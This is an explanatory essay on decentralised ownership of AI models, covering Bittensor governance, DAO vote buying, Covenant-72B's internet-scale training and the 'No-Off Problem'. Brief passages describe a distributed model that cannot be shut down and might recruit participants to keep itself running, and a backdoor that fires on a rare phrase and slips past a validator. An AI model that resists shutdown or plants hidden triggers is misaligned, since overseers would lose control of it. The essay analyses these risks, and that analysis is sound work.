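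Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) would let others block changes, but the network had not adopted it by August 2026. One of up to 20 selected proposers would submit a change, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve it within seven days. Up to 32 reviewers, chosen from the owners of leading subnets and the people with the most stake, would then have between one and two days to cancel it, which would require at least 51% of them to vote against it.

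With all 32 seats filled, 17 reviewers would have to object in time to block a change. A proposer and two Triumvirate members could therefore change the network whenever 16 reviewers were unavailable or indifferent. The plan would still be an improvement, because at present nobody outside the foundation can formally block anything.

A founder can also have power that no rule gives him. Sam Dare's company, Covenant AI, which had trained Bittensor's most famous model, left the network in 2026, and Dare called its decentralisation "theatre". BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports that he accused the co-founder Jacob Steeves of exercising much more control than the public realised. Covenant AI complained of suspended payments to its subnets, lost moderation rights and conspicuous token sales that put it under economic pressure. TAO's price fell by about 18%.

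Nobody had independently confirmed the accusations when BTC-ECHO published them, and Dare was a party to the dispute. Even if the accusation about token sales is wrong in this case, the general risk is worth taking seriously. Anyone with enough tokens can lower the pay of everyone who earns them by selling, without needing a key or a vote. People close to Steeves responded by announcing a new system that would tie ownership of a subnet more closely to locked-up tokens.

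### Votes for sale

In many decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), token holders vote on the software and the shared funds, but few usually take part. In July 2024, token holders of Compound, a lending service, voted 682,191 to 633,636 to put about $24 million into a scheme run by the group that had proposed it. Holders cast votes with only about 13% of the 10 million tokens, so less than 7% of the total was enough to win. The group gave up the plan a few days later, after other members objected.

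Voters may not own the tokens they vote with. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency, used it to get more than two thirds of the votes in a project called Beanstalk, approved a transfer of its reserves and repaid the loan, all in a single transaction. Beanstalk lost roughly $180 million. A network can prevent this kind of attack by counting only tokens that people locked up before the proposal appeared.

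Vote buying is harder to stop with tokens than with shares, because regulators can find out who the shareholders are, whereas the owner of a wallet is often anonymous. Suppose a million people each own $100 worth of tokens in a jointly owned AI model, and someone offers $1 for each vote in favour of a plan that would halve the tokens' value. Every holder would lose $50 if the plan passed, but a single vote almost never changes the result, so each is better off taking the dollar. The buyer gets a majority for about $500,000, and the holders lose $50 million. A buyer who wants the model to serve a political purpose might consider $500,000 a very low price.

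### One model, many machines

Token networks can also pay people to train a model together. In an ordinary data centre, thousands of chips exchange results after every training step, over connections far faster than the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how Covenant AI trained a model over ordinary internet links by making the exchanges rare and small:

1. Each participant has a full copy of the model and trains it on an assigned part of the data for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes.
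2. The participant's software works out how much each parameter has changed. From every block of 4,096 changes, it sends only the 64 largest, heavily rounded, and carries what it left out into the next round.
3. A validator tests a sample of the contributions by checking whether the model predicts text better with them. A contribution that helps more with random text than with the participant's assigned text gets a negative score, because the participant may have copied it.
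4. Everyone downloads the contributions that the validator selected, averages them and updates their own copy, so that all the copies match again.

Each change sent takes 12 bits to give its position and 2 bits to give its value. With 64 changes sent for every 4,096 parameters, the average is about 0.22 bits per parameter instead of the usual 32, which makes the message 146 times smaller. For 72 billion parameters, each participant sends about 2 gigabytes a round instead of 288. The exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips were training almost 95% of the time.

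Lidin and colleagues compare their model with two earlier models trained over the internet. The last row of the table shows training compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, the same rule of thumb as for Apertus.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the code | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI |
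| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Participants | Up to 14 machines at once | – | Up to 20 contributors at once, at least 70 in total |
| Who could join | Approved participants | Approved participants | Anyone, but a validator chose whose work counted |
| Final weights | Published | Published | Published |
| Operations | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ |

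Only Covenant-72B was open to strangers, and Covenant AI expected each participant to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. On average, fewer than 17 participants contributed to each round. They exchanged their work through the storage service of one company, Cloudflare, and used the data and method that Covenant AI chose. Covenant AI then turned the model into a chatbot in a last stage of training outside the network.

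The participants were therefore more like contractors than owners. They earned tokens for their work but had no vote on what the model should be, and Covenant AI could have redirected the project by changing the code. They ended up with the same rights to the model as everyone else, because it was published under the Apache licence, which nobody can withdraw. Publishing the model also gave Covenant AI some independence from Bittensor, because it could leave the network without losing the model.

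The runs are also much smaller than those of leading developers. Twenty participants with eight chips each have 160 chips in total, while Meta alone planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips by the end of 2024, according to *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024). Training the larger Apertus model took about 13 times as much computing as training Covenant-72B. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B, if the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations is right.

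Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. This is good evidence that the method works, but Llama 2 came out in 2023, so the comparison also suggests how far behind the leading developers such a project was in 2026. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, its large model of November 2025, on a single cluster of 512 chips, starting from a Chinese company's open weights.

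### A model that nobody holds whole

Alexander Long of Pluralis Research thinks paying people for their computing power could close the gap in scale. He points to Bitcoin, whose miners used about 17 gigawatts of power on average in 2022, roughly 70 times as much as Meta's 350,000 chips would need. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, peaked at less than 1% of the computing power of those chips.

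Bitcoin shows that strangers will buy enormous amounts of hardware if a network pays them. It is weaker evidence about training, because its machines hardly need to communicate, whereas machines training a model have to combine their work constantly. In 2024, Long acknowledged that no system yet had all the necessary properties at the scale of leading models.

His proposal, Protocol Learning, would pay contributors with part-ownership of the model. The network would split the model into parts and spread copies of each part among the participants. In return for their computing power, they would receive credentials that let them use the model or sell access to it. These credentials would be worthless if anyone could extract the finished model, because someone would then run it more cheaply in a data centre and the contributors would earn nothing. Long therefore wants extraction to require more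 computing power than training the model again from scratch.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) offers a method for this. It repeatedly changes the parts of the model in ways that cancel out when the parts work together. As a simplified example, suppose one participant multiplies a number by 3 and another multiplies the result by 4, so the number is multiplied by 12 overall. The network can double the first multiplier and halve the second, giving 6 and 2, which still multiply to 12. Thirty seconds later, it can instead multiply the original 3 by five and divide the original 4 by five, giving 15 and 0.8. A thief who copies the 6 first and the 0.8 later gets 4.8 instead of 12, so the copied parts don't work together. The real method does this with large matrices. Changing them every 30 seconds makes the model's responses about 3% slower and requires 10%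 more chip memory.

A group that held every part at once could presumably still assemble the model. The protection therefore depends on how many independent people hold the parts, and one company might pose as many separate holders.

A jointly trained model in which many people held tradable rights would be the closest thing yet to distributed ownership of an AI system. But most of the rights would go to whoever supplied the most computing. Long accepts that larger contributors would have more influence and notes that centralised clusters could also join. If ownership carried votes, a cloud company that supplied 51% of the computing would control the model as a majority shareholder controls a company.

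### Nobody can switch it off

Long himself names the most serious danger, which he calls the "No-Off Problem". A few people can shut down a company's model by cutting the power to its data centre, but a model spread over a network keeps running as long as enough participants stay online, and they have a financial reason to stay. If some leave, the model's earnings can attract others. A persuasive enough model might recruit new participants itself.

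How many people it would take to stop such a model depends on how the network stores it. Suppose the model has 50 parts, each held by 20 of the network's 1,000 participants. The model needs every part, so it stops if all 20 holders of any one part leave together. But if the network detects the first departures and copies that part to newcomers, the model keeps running, and a shutdown may need nearly everyone's cooperation. This design would prevent a government from censoring the model, but also from shutting it down to end a disaster.

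Long discusses an emergency measure for stopping training. If the network checks contributions only occasionally and fines people for bad ones, a government could join under many names, submit harmful work and accept the fines until training fails. This would no longer work if the network could easily check every contribution, and it wouldn't stop a model that had already finished training. The remaining option would be to disrupt the communications that connect the participants.

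He nevertheless argues that Protocol Learning would reduce the overall risk. Developers would have less reason to race one another if the largest models required cooperation. Smaller countries could own part of a leading model. Nobody could take the weights and remove the safeguards, as people can with a published model. These are advantages over both a monopoly and open weights, provided the participants want the safeguards. If most participants would earn more without the safeguards, they could vote to remove them for everybody.

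His claim that public data and methods would eliminate the risk of hidden flaws is too strong. A stranger's contribution can contain something harmful even when the data is public. Covenant AI's validator, for example, checks mainly whether a contribution improves the model's prediction of ordinary text. An attacker could submit one that does this but also makes the model misbehave whenever a rare phrase appears, and the check would probably miss it.

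### Harm without an owner

If a jointly run system harms someone, the victim needs a person or organisation to sue. Anonymous participants make this difficult, but not always impossible. In 2023 an American federal court fined Ooki DAO, a trading organisation run by token holders, $643,542 for breaking the rules on derivatives. The court treated the DAO as an association that could be sued. The regulator won by default because nobody appeared to defend the DAO, and collecting money from such a defendant may be hard.

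An AI agent may have no members. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines a program that prepares tax returns, collects the fees and pays for its own servers. If the record of its owner disappears, the program can carry on as before. It may undercut its competitors, because the authorities can't find anyone to tax. Some owners might therefore hide their connection to an agent. Agents can also create other agents that no person asked for.

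Fagan, a law professor, would use old rules of property to give such systems an owner. If someone can trace an agent to its creator, it belongs to the creator. If nobody can trace it, but it runs on a server that only one person or company uses, it goes with the server. If it runs in a large commercial cloud, it belongs to the first person who breaks its encryption and takes custody of it. The new owner then has to pay the agent's taxes and has a reason to improve it.

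Some agents would cost more to capture than they are worth to a new owner. For example, capturing an agent that sends out fraudulent invoices might cost $50,000 when its legitimate uses are worth only $20,000, so nobody would do it. Fagan proposes that a government or charity pay a bounty in such cases, and here anything above $30,000 would be enough. If the agent does $1 million of damage a year, the public would gain a great deal from its capture.

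Bounties would need careful rules, because people might release troublesome agents so that their friends could collect the reward, or break into a system that has an owner and claim that they couldn't find one. Letting the captor keep the agent is reasonable for a program that prepares tax returns, but with a very capable AI it would put an ownerless system under the sole ownership of whoever was best at breaking into computers. A government could instead pay the bounty only to people who hand the system over or shut it down.

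Bounties would work badly against the kind of model Long proposes, since no hunter could take possession of the whole model. The government could pay participants to disconnect. If 1,000 participants each earned $1,000 a month, paying them twice as much would cost $2 million a month. But others would soon join the network so they could be paid to leave.
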